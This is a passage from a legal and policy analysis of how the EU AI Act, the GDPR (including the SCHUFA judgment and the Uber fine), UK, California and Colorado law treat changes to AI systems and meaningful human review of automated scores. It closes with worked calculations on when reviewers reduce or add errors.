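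The manual rule is probably the safest of the five. The definition requires a change to the AI system, and telling assessors to set the score aside for claimants with irregular earnings changes neither the software nor the scores. Schnurr does list changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may alter a system's risk profile and so affect compliance. That concern seems reasonable if an office removes oversight, for example by telling staff to confirm every score above 90 without review. It is much weaker for a rule that sends more claims to a person. The rule's status is less clear if the office builds it into the software as a filter in front of the model.

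Prompts matter when the vendor has built its system on a large language model, because these standing instructions can change the model's behaviour without retraining. An employer that tells a screening tool to write its summaries in Dutch has probably not affected compliance, but telling it to favour candidates without career breaks may change how the tool treats women, and it is hard to see how the vendor's assessment could have covered that. Schnurr counts revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the system-level changes that can affect compliance. A prompt can also create a high-risk system. If a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that prompts the model to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose.

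Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A deployer that can't change the model can't do this itself, but some vendors offer it as a service. Schnurr lists retraining on new datasets as a change that affects compliance when it alters accuracy for different groups of people. However, he treats routine retraining on another twelve months of the same kind of data as a borderline case, even if performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. A benefits office that paid for fine-tuning on its own claims to fix the errors on irregular earnings would be trying to change accuracy for one group, which looks like a substantial modification unless the vendor planned for it. If the vendor does the work as part of its own product, it remains the provider and is responsible for any new conformity assessment.

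A new purpose is the clearest trigger, at least when the deployer moves from one listed use to another. If the city started using its fraud score to vet applicants for city jobs, the purpose would change from public benefits to recruitment, and Schnurr considers that such a shift can be assumed to be substantial. He finds it less clear when a retailer extends a tool assessed for entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, since the purpose is still recruitment. The position is also uncertain when staff gradually move into a high-risk use. Human resources employees who use a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs may begin asking it to compare candidates, and at some point the company may have become a provider without anyone deciding that it should.

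In most of these cases the answer depends on the vendor's initial assessment. Schnurr points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define it. A broad assessment takes the vendor more work at the start but lets customers adjust the system freely. A narrow one saves the vendor work but leaves the legal risk with each customer that departs from the tested settings. A deployer that cannot change the model can make few adjustments, so it should ask before signing which ones the assessment covers.

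Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own. He recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the regime, which suits companies that update their software often. He also raises the objection that many small updates, none of them substantial, could add up to a different system. As a possible safeguard, he suggests that someone periodically reassess the accumulated changes.

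Even one permitted update to a system can impair another that depends on it. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor recalibrates a tool that estimates surgical risk, making it more accurate for elderly patients. A second vendor's alarm system on the ward uses those estimates and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The same could happen in a benefits office where one product estimates a claimant's income and another uses that estimate to score the claim for fraud.

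Colorado's 2024 AI statute used a similar term, "intentional and substantial modification", but defined it as a deliberate change to an AI system that results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Whoever made such a change counted as a developer. The EU definition starts instead from the vendor's assessment. An employer that lowers a cut-off within the vendor's tested range does not meet the EU definition, but under the Colorado wording it would still have to consider whether the new setting creates a foreseeable risk of discrimination. Fine-tuning that made a model less accurate for everyone equally might count as a modification in the EU but not in Colorado. Colorado's legislature has revisited the statute since 2024, so this comparison covers only the original wording.

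### Whether the duty falls on the right party

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act assigns the problem of automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The Act names the bias only in Article 14, which binds the vendor, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff. The psychological research they draw on attributes it to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability for results and interface design. The vendor controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer sets the reviewers' workload.

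They attribute the mismatch to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which regulates whoever puts a product on the market. There is a practical case for that approach when the model is closed, because only the vendor can redesign the screen, and one redesign benefits every customer. But a well-designed screen will not help much if the office allows only two minutes per claim.

Laux and Ruschemeier also offer a defense of the Act, based on a reading they consider plausible. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training and support, and it can be read together with Article 14. If legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, then competence should include knowing about it, and deployers should have to address the causes they control. This interpretation is sensible, but a deployer facing a fine would point out that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

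A stronger reply is that the two articles together provide a way to regulate workload. Where the vendor does not build oversight measures into the system, it must identify measures for the deployer to take, and the deployer must follow the instructions that contain them. A vendor could therefore write that a reviewer should handle no more than 30 flagged claims a day, and the deployer would have to comply. But vendors have a reason not to set such limits, because customers often buy the system to save staff time, and a competitor's instructions may require less. It seems an authority could solve this problem by asking vendors to justify the workload their measures assume.

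Vendors may also have an incentive to make overseers too distrustful. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not the opposite error of rejecting good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that vendors may design systems that encourage overseers to overcorrect, leaving the deployer and the affected people to bear the consequences. In the benefits office, a reviewer who distrusts every flag lets more fraud through, which costs the city money but does not harm the honest claimant in front of her. When the output favours the person, as when a hiring tool recommends an applicant, that person can lose the job because of needless distrust.

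Dividing the duty between vendor and deployer also assumes that the vendor understands its product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that a vendor building on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, and that its customers may then struggle to oversee the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, identify further tacit assumptions in the Act: that a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that the parties have distinct roles. They accept that these assumptions may hold for many conventional systems, and a fraud score is a conventional system. They expect them to fail for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

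### Whether anyone can test compliance

Authorities need to be able to tell when a vendor or deployer has breached its oversight duty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been told about over-reliance. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

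A checklist is easy to use, but oversight can pass it without working. In the invented office, reviewers who catch half of the 480 wrong flags leave 240 standing, while reviewers who catch only a tenth leave 432. Both groups could have the same training and the same stop button, so they would get the same result on a checklist.

Testing the reviewers would show what share of wrongly flagged claims they catch, but it takes work. The office could add 100 old claims it knows to be honest, each with a high score attached, to the reviewers' queue and count how many they clear. That would add a sixth to the year's 600 flagged files. If the true catch rate were 50%, reviewers would usually clear between 40 and 60 of the claims. That is precise enough to rule out a rate of 10%, but not to show whether a new screen layout had raised the rate from 50% to 55%. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear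 how often to repeat such tests, for example after a system update or a change of staff, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They propose using a checklist first and testing people where it gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for benefits decisions, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong.

It is even harder to prove that automation bias caused a particular bad decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision will rarely be enough evidence, since careful reviewers also make mistakes, and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps could make it unnecessary to establish a reviewer's state of mind, for example if the log shows that she confirmed 60 flags in 20 minutes.

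The vendor and deployer will sometimes disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose vendor promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the vendor's target. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in so small a sample. The vendor's figure doesn't bind the overseer, because she has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed ratios.

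These difficulties weaken enforcement, but the duties still have force. An authority can establish that a system has no override, or that the designated overseer lacks the power to pay a claim, without assessing anyone's psychology. The hard cases are those in which every formal requirement is met and the reviewers still agree with the machine. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

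### Guidelines and standards

Official guidance on most of these questions was still missing in the second half of 2026. *Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements, on Articles 25 and 26, and on substantial modification. In May, the Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) and accompanying examples. Bollard, King and colleagues report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the draft was more than three months late, was open for comment until 23 June and left the compliance obligations to later guidance. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. He wants them to list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance on medical software does.

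The technical standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is also a draft. Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into specifications, and a vendor that follows one is presumed to comply once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first such reference for high-risk AI, for a standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on the oversight standard, after which the drafters still have to consider comments. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called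 for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that vendors cannot satisfy Article 14 with a warning in the manual. The oversight standard may do less to address the causes of that bias that lie with the deployer, because DIN describes it as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means vendors. Vendors may also have to design their oversight measures before the standard is final. The Commission had proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but the Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

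## When human involvement counts as meaningful

The AI Act's oversight duties will apply to a high-risk system whether or not a person makes the final decision. Under data-protection law, by contrast, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It applies if the benefits office's software refuses a claim and nobody looks at it, but generally not if a caseworker studies the file and decides.

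This gives deployers a reason to put a person between the score and the decision, and the simplest arrangement is someone who clicks "confirm" on every refusal. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, refused to count a token gesture as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and they contain little about scores that come from another company.

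### The SCHUFA judgment

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a case in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the elements of the score and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her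 complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) of the GDPR where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22(1) applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that the score had significant effects, since banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

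The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank generally doesn't have that information, so the applicant might not get an explanation from either company.

The CJEU held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring authorised such scores, which that court seriously doubted because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

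Under this reasoning, the lender's staff do not affect whether the processing is "solely" automated, because that depends only on how SCHUFA made the score. Their role matters to whether the lender draws strongly on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff took part in decisions but almost always followed the score. That reading fits the Court's logic, though the judgment does not discuss what bank employees did with the scores. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the lenders' practice. A court that found that lenders relied less on the score could reach a different result without departing from the judgment.

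### A lender that cannot alter the score

The judgment settles less about the lender than about the credit agency, because the CJEU assumed for the sake of argument that the lender's refusal might also be an automated decision but did not rule on it. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off without looking at the application would seem to meet all three conditions itself. *SCHUFA case*, a note by the law firm TLT, predicts potentially significant effects on lenders as well as credit agencies.

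The lender cannot change the score, but it can change how strongly it draws on the score. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below its cut-off and it refuses 990 of them. If it lowers the cut-off so that only 600 fall below it, and refuses 594 of those, it lends to more people but relies on the score just as heavily, because it still refuses 99% of applicants below the cut-off. To rely on the score less, the lender would need its staff to examine payslips and existing debts and approve applicants whose evidence outweighs a low score. If they approved 250 of the original 1,000, the refusal rate would fall to 75%, and the lender would have a much better argument that the score did not determine the outcome. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so it is uncertain whether 75% would be low enough.

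An applicant may also need to deal with both companies. If SCHUFA corrects a wrong entry, the lender still has to reconsider the application. An exception from the lender gets the applicant the loan but doesn't change the low score that the next lender will see.

The benefits office differs from OQ's lender in its relationship with the company that produces the score. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and passed them to independent companies. A vendor that only runs software on the office's instructions does not normally decide why or how to process the claimants' data, so the law would probably treat the score as the office's own. The office could not then argue that the vendor had made the decision.

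The judgment also helps claimants when a national law authorises automated decisions. A public office will usually rely on such a law, since it does not contract with claimants and can hardly ask for freely given consent from people who need the money. Article 22(3) grants the rights to obtain human intervention, give one's point of view and challenge the decision only where the deployer relies on a contract or consent. But the CJEU held that a national law must provide at least the same rights.

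### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion penalty, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that had received the complaint,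 reports that the Dutch authority classed the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

Article 22 applies regardless of who wrote the software. Uber used its own system and could have changed it, but the benefits office would be doing the same thing as Uber if it licensed a product that freezes payments whenever a score exceeds 80 and no one looked at the claim first. The office may be able to switch off the automatic freeze and send those claims to a caseworker. If not, it has to find another way to have a person review each claim before payments are frozen, or stop using the product for this purpose.

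The Dutch authority's treatment of temporary suspensions is especially relevant to such an office, which might see a freeze as a preliminary step, with the real decision coming after the investigation. But a claimant whose rent is due during the freeze has still lost the income, just as the suspended drivers had. The case is less useful to an office that does have reviewers, because the authority found no human intervention at all and so did not have to determine how much would have been enough.

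### The United Kingdom and California

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. A fraud score is a form of profiling, so the more it determines the outcome, the harder it is to call the caseworker's part meaningful. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, although that judgment does not bind UK courts.

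The article doesn't define "meaningful". The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. Under its earlier guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Failing to meet the standard for meaningful involvement has lighter consequences for a deployer in the UK than in the EU, because UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions if the deployer provides safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

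California's test is in regulations under its consumer privacy act, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. The duties apply only if a business uses the technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An employer whose recruiters meet all three conditions is outside the rules on automated decisions. A city benefits office is also outside them, because the privacy act regulates businesses. As introduced in 2026, the California bill SB 947 would separately stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

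Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, though Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, says they have "vastly different thresholds". A real review by a person takes a system outside California's rules, but the system can still be covered in Colorado, where coverage under the statute depends on whether the output influenced the decision. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

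### Colorado's definition, element by element

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the state's 2024 AI statute. The old definition of "intentional and substantial modification" depended on discrimination risk, but the term now means a deliberate change that materially alters what the system is used for.

The new statute covers decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover the hypothetical office's fraud score, but it would cover an eligibility score. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", within limits. The statute defines that review in more detail than any of the other laws do.

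Under the statute, the reviewer must be someone the deployer has designated, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision and not just the output. An employee who can delete a score from the file but cannot offer the applicant an interview would not qualify.

The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", such as a tenant's payment records rather than a score computed from them. "Available" presumably means the reviewer need not search for records that neither side has. The first proposed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required the reviewer to know enough about the subject to match the seriousness of the decision. Under that August draft, since superseded by later versions, training had to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information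 the system considers, and the subject itself, so that the reviewer could tell when more evidence would help.

The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This is the only element that concerns what the reviewer does rather than what the deployer provides, and it is the hardest to prove. To support it, the draft would have required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It would also have barred senior management from steering the reviewer and required the deployer to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

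Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. The statute does not require disclosure of source code, model weights or other trade secrets for this purpose. Review of a closed model's output can therefore be meaningful if the vendor, which has its own disclosure duties, supplies the information the reviewer needs.

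The August draft also prohibited the use of automated decision-making technology to assist in the review. The statute's definition of that technology leaves out tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for human review. Under the draft, a reviewer could probably run a foreign payslip through translation software, but could not get a second automated score. The ban is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's need to know the principal factors, since the original system may be the only source of them. The sensible reading is that the reviewer may study the first output but may not have a machine reassess the case.

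### Review when the deployer cannot correct the system

The August draft addressed systems that the deployer cannot repair. Its main example was a property company that uses a tool to predict whether low-income tenants will pay rent, and declines to renew one tenant's lease because of the prediction.

In one version of the example, the tool counted violations of the rental agreement, but its data didn't show that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the tool would be pointless because that fact would still be missing, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence directly. In another version, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the tool seems to have malfunctioned. The company can then audit and correct the tool and run the decision again. If the company cannot correct it, the reviewer must look at the tenant's primary evidence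 afresh ("De Novo").

A deployer that cannot change its model would often be in that last position, and the draft's answer is good. The deployer can read a rent ledger without access to the model. Its inability to repair the tool is a reason for more human work and does not excuse letting the result stand.

A third example was less satisfactory. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, the customer asks for a review, and the reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the credit score was below the threshold. The draft required no further look at the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that a reviewer consider relevant, available primary evidence. It would also be dangerous in a case like that of the claimants with irregular earnings, where the model works as designed and is still wrong. The draft could have helped such claimants, because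 it called for a review of additional evidence when a decision concerned an "atypical circumstance". But the reviewer would have to recognise the circumstance as atypical before deciding what kind of review to carry out.

### When a score "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's statute applies only if an output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a negligible ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. The Colorado Department of Law proposed two standards for material influence in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, and asked which to adopt.

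Both standards presumed that an output such as a score or ranking materially influences a decision if it concerns the individual, it is consistent with the outcome, and the decision-maker reviewed it or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. They differed in how a deployer could rebut that presumption.

Under Standard 1, a factor was negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It did not become negligible just because other factors mattered more. The deployer could show, for instance, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before the score was available, had never viewed the score, or had made a decision that went against it. Under Standard 2, a factor was negligible if it was not substantial, and it could be negligible if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The deployer could show that the decision-maker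 had independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that the decision-maker had the authority and understanding to make a decision based on it.

Suppose a hiring manager gives interviews 90% of the weight and an AI score 10%, and hires the candidate who did best on both. Under Standard 1, the statute covers the score because 10% is more than trifling, unless the manager has evidence such as a choice recorded before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the interviews could make the score negligible, and the employer could avoid the statute by proving that the interviews took place. Standard 1 would have encouraged employers to hide the score until the manager had formed a view. Standard 2 seems worse in this respect because it removes that incentive, and a judgment recorded beforehand is much better evidence of independence than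 a later account of the manager's thinking.

The state chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but objected to the presumption. It covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same result as the tool on independent grounds, so he argued that it "conflates correlation with causation" and penalises accurate tools. He also found the draft's requirements for human review more prescriptive than the statute. EPIC, a privacy organisation that testified at the hearing on 26 October, was instead concerned that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility.

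Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. An employer knows what its managers read and how long they took, while a rejected applicant has no way of finding out.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The adopted text keeps a presumption for scores and rankings that the deployer reviews before or during the decision. Evidence for rebutting it includes a decision that went against the output. The deployer can also show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, with the necessary expertise and authority and "the time reasonably necessary" to do it. In one of the rules' examples, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their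 scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the first name on the ranked list cannot. The rules still forbid automated help in the review that a rejected person requests.

Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final as of 3 December. Enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. National Law Review dates the court's stay to 27 April 2026. It expects the new statute to make many of xAI's claims moot, because the statute removed the algorithmic discrimination duties that xAI had mainly attacked.

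In the August notice, the Colorado Department of Law also observed that the statute does not explicitly address deployers that rely on a system a vendor operates for them. It asked, for example, who should be responsible for the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. The draft rules published with the notice defined "deploy" as using a system in a way that materially influences a decision. Under that definition, an employer that only reads the agency's scores would be a deployer.

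### What the tests have in common

The laws use different words and apply at different moments, but they ask for much the same things.

| Element | EU | United Kingdom | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To approve, modify or override the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Competence | Required by the 2018 guidelines | Required by the ICO's guidance | Training, and information about the output | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
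| Own look at the evidence | All relevant data | Input data and other factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information |
| Independence | More than a token gesture; no strong reliance on the score | Depends partly on the extent of profiling | No defaulting to the output | A decision based on the reviewer's own analysis |
| Timing | Before the decision | "In the taking of the decision" | Enough time to review; also after an adverse outcome | Before the decision |

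The deployer largely controls whether reviewers have authority and competence, although the vendor has to explain what the model's output means. These two are also the easiest to document, but a reviewer can have both without ever examining a case file.

Reviewers need to examine the evidence themselves to have a basis for disagreeing with the system. A reviewer who sees only a score of 85 and a label can only trust the score or guess. Deployers can usually supply the evidence without access to the model, because payslips, rent ledgers and work samples exist outside the system. This is harder when a vendor-hosted tool collects its own data, since the deployer may have to ask the vendor for the records behind a score.

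An independent reviewer is free from pressure by management as well as from undue influence by the machine. Colorado's August draft addressed pressure from management through its rules on steering and retaliation, but California's definition and the UK's statute don't mention such pressure. A court could still reach the same result under those laws, because a reviewer who fears their supervisor arguably also lacks real authority.

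The reviewer needs enough time to consider the file, and the review has to happen while it can still prevent the harm. A careful review in April does not make a refusal in March any less automated, though it may well satisfy the separate right to human intervention afterwards. Uber's drivers, for example, lost income from the moment of deactivation. Colorado's August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome, where possible, until any requested review was finished.

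### Ten seconds per file

Suppose a reviewer in the invented benefits office spends ten seconds on each of the year's 600 flagged claims, or 100 minutes in total. The reviewer is experienced, has full authority to pay claims and is not in conflict with management.

In ten seconds, a reviewer can read a name and a score but can't compare a seasonal worker's payslips with the weeks in which she claimed benefits. The reviewer therefore fails on evidence and time, and in practice on independence too, because they have only the score to rely on. A European court would have good grounds to call these refusals solely automated. An employer that reviewed job applicants this way would struggle to rebut Colorado's presumption or to show the analysis that California requires.

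No law sets a minimum review time, and some files take only seconds to review. If the first page shows that the system counted the same payslip twice, ten seconds may be enough. A log of the time spent on each file, with a reason for each decision, is therefore better evidence of meaningful review than an average time. If reviewers have too little time per file, the office can fix this without the vendor by hiring more reviewers or flagging fewer claims, though flagging fewer claims means missing more fraud.

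### Applicants the recruiter never sees

In another of the August draft's examples, an employer uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose the tool shows the recruiter only those 10 applications. The recruiter spends half an hour reading each one and rejects two that the tool had ranked highly.

The recruiter's review of those ten people is as good as any law requires, but nobody reviewed the other 77. The recruiter may have authority over every application, but cannot use it on people the screen leaves out. The GDPR's preamble gives e-recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision, which describes the 77 rejections well. Under California's definition, too, the employer has used the output to reject them without human involvement.

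Colorado's statute covers outputs that affect a decision by "constraining" it, and the presumption in both proposed standards extended to outputs used to screen what the decision-maker sees. Standard 1 may have left a loophole, because it let an employer offer evidence that the decision-maker had not viewed the output. An employer might have argued that the recruiter never saw the 77 low scores, but it would be perverse if the tool fell outside the law because it hid the applicants as well as their scores.

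The employer may be able to change the display even though it cannot change the model. If the vendor offers a full list, the recruiter can read all 87 applications, perhaps with the ranking hidden. Reading a random ten of the 77 rejected applications takes less time and would help the employer find out what the tool gets wrong, but the other 67 would still be rejected without human involvement. If the software cannot show rejected applicants, the employer needs another way to see their applications, such as receiving them by email before they enter the tool.

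### A reviewer who always agrees

The hardest case is a reviewer who studies every file properly and has the authority to disagree with the automated decision, but never does. The results look the same as those of a reviewer who has only ten seconds per file and accepts every decision.

This reviewer counts as involved under California's definition, which requires analysis and authority but not disagreement. In Colorado, the presumption applies, but an employer can rebut it with evidence of the reviewer's work. The EU position is less certain. SCHUFA rested on a finding that low scores led to refusals in almost all cases, and this reviewer would produce the same pattern. A lender could reply that it does not "draw strongly" on a score if its staff would have reached the same result without it. That seems right in principle, but the lender would need evidence of what its staff would have decided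 without the score.

The more accurate a tool is, the less suspicious it is when a reviewer always agrees with it. Suppose 97% of a tool's recommendations are correct and the reviewer never makes a mistake. The reviewer has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of agreeing with 20 recommendations in a row, so a short run of agreement proves nothing. The chance of agreeing with 100 in a row is about 5%, which would justify a closer look. In the benefits office, only 120 of the 600 flags are correct. A perfect reviewer would confirm five randomly chosen flags in a row about three times in 10,000, so someone who confirms all five is almost certainly either not studying the files or not competent to judge them.

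Colorado's August draft defined a meaningful review as one that "could change" the adverse outcome, which is close to the tracking condition that Baum and colleagues describe. This is the right test for this reviewer because it concerns what would have happened if the file had supported the applicant. A deployer can check this by planting test files or by having the reviewer record a judgment before the score appears. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. That is reasonable for a single case, but a deployer should not set a target number of overrides, since a reviewer could meet it by reversing decisions at random.

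## How well people correct automated outputs

A reviewer can meet every legal test for meaningful review and still make an office's decisions worse. Reviewers correct some of a system's mistakes, but they also overturn some correct outputs. Because most systems are right more often than they are wrong, overturning even a small share of the correct outputs can create more errors than the reviewer removes.

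### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no output and a reviewer either accepts or reverses it. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. The error rate after review is therefore:

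e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f

Review helps only if this is lower than e, which means:

e·d > (1 − e)·f

If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of them, review reduces total errors only when the reviewer reverses less than about 2.1% of the right outputs. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 wrong outputs, and reversing 2.1% of the 950 right ones creates 20 new errors. A reviewer who reversed 5% of the right outputs would raise the total from 50 errors to about 78.

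| System error rate (e) | Highest f at which review breaks even, if d = 40% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% |

The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. But a deployer can choose which outputs its reviewers see. In the invented benefits office, reviewers see only the 600 flagged claims, 480 of which are wrongly flagged. Even a reviewer who cleared every flag would remove 480 errors and create 120. If reviewers rechecked all 10,000 claims instead, only 5.6% of the outputs they saw would be wrong. A reviewer who caught 40% of those errors would then have to keep f, the share of correct outputs wrongly changed, below about 2.4% to reduce the total number of errors.

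The inequality counts every error equally. A city that thinks refusing an honest claimant is worse than paying a dishonest one can multiply each side by the harm its errors do. It may then accept a review that increases the number of errors but makes them less serious.

### Missed errors and false corrections

Many experiments report how often people follow wrong advice, which gives d, but not how often they reject right advice. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both. They showed 2,784 online participants tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written, and asked whether the value was correct. Four of the seven scored tables had a wrong value.

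Participants judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. Their checking helped because so many values were wrong; accepting every value would have scored three out of seven, or 43%. The published figures imply, very roughly, that participants rejected two-thirds of the wrong values and a third of the right ones. If only 5% of values had been wrong, the same behaviour would have increased the errors per 1,000 values from 50 to more than 300. People may become less suspicious of a system that is usually right, but participants here behaved much the same whether the first three values they saw were all right or all wrong.

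Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognise. They did even worse on one correct value, which 79% of them rejected because accepting it required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity. The benefits office's errors on irregular earnings are more like the rule errors than the typing errors, because nothing in the file looks wrong to a reviewer who does not know how to assign a seasonal worker's pay to the right weeks.

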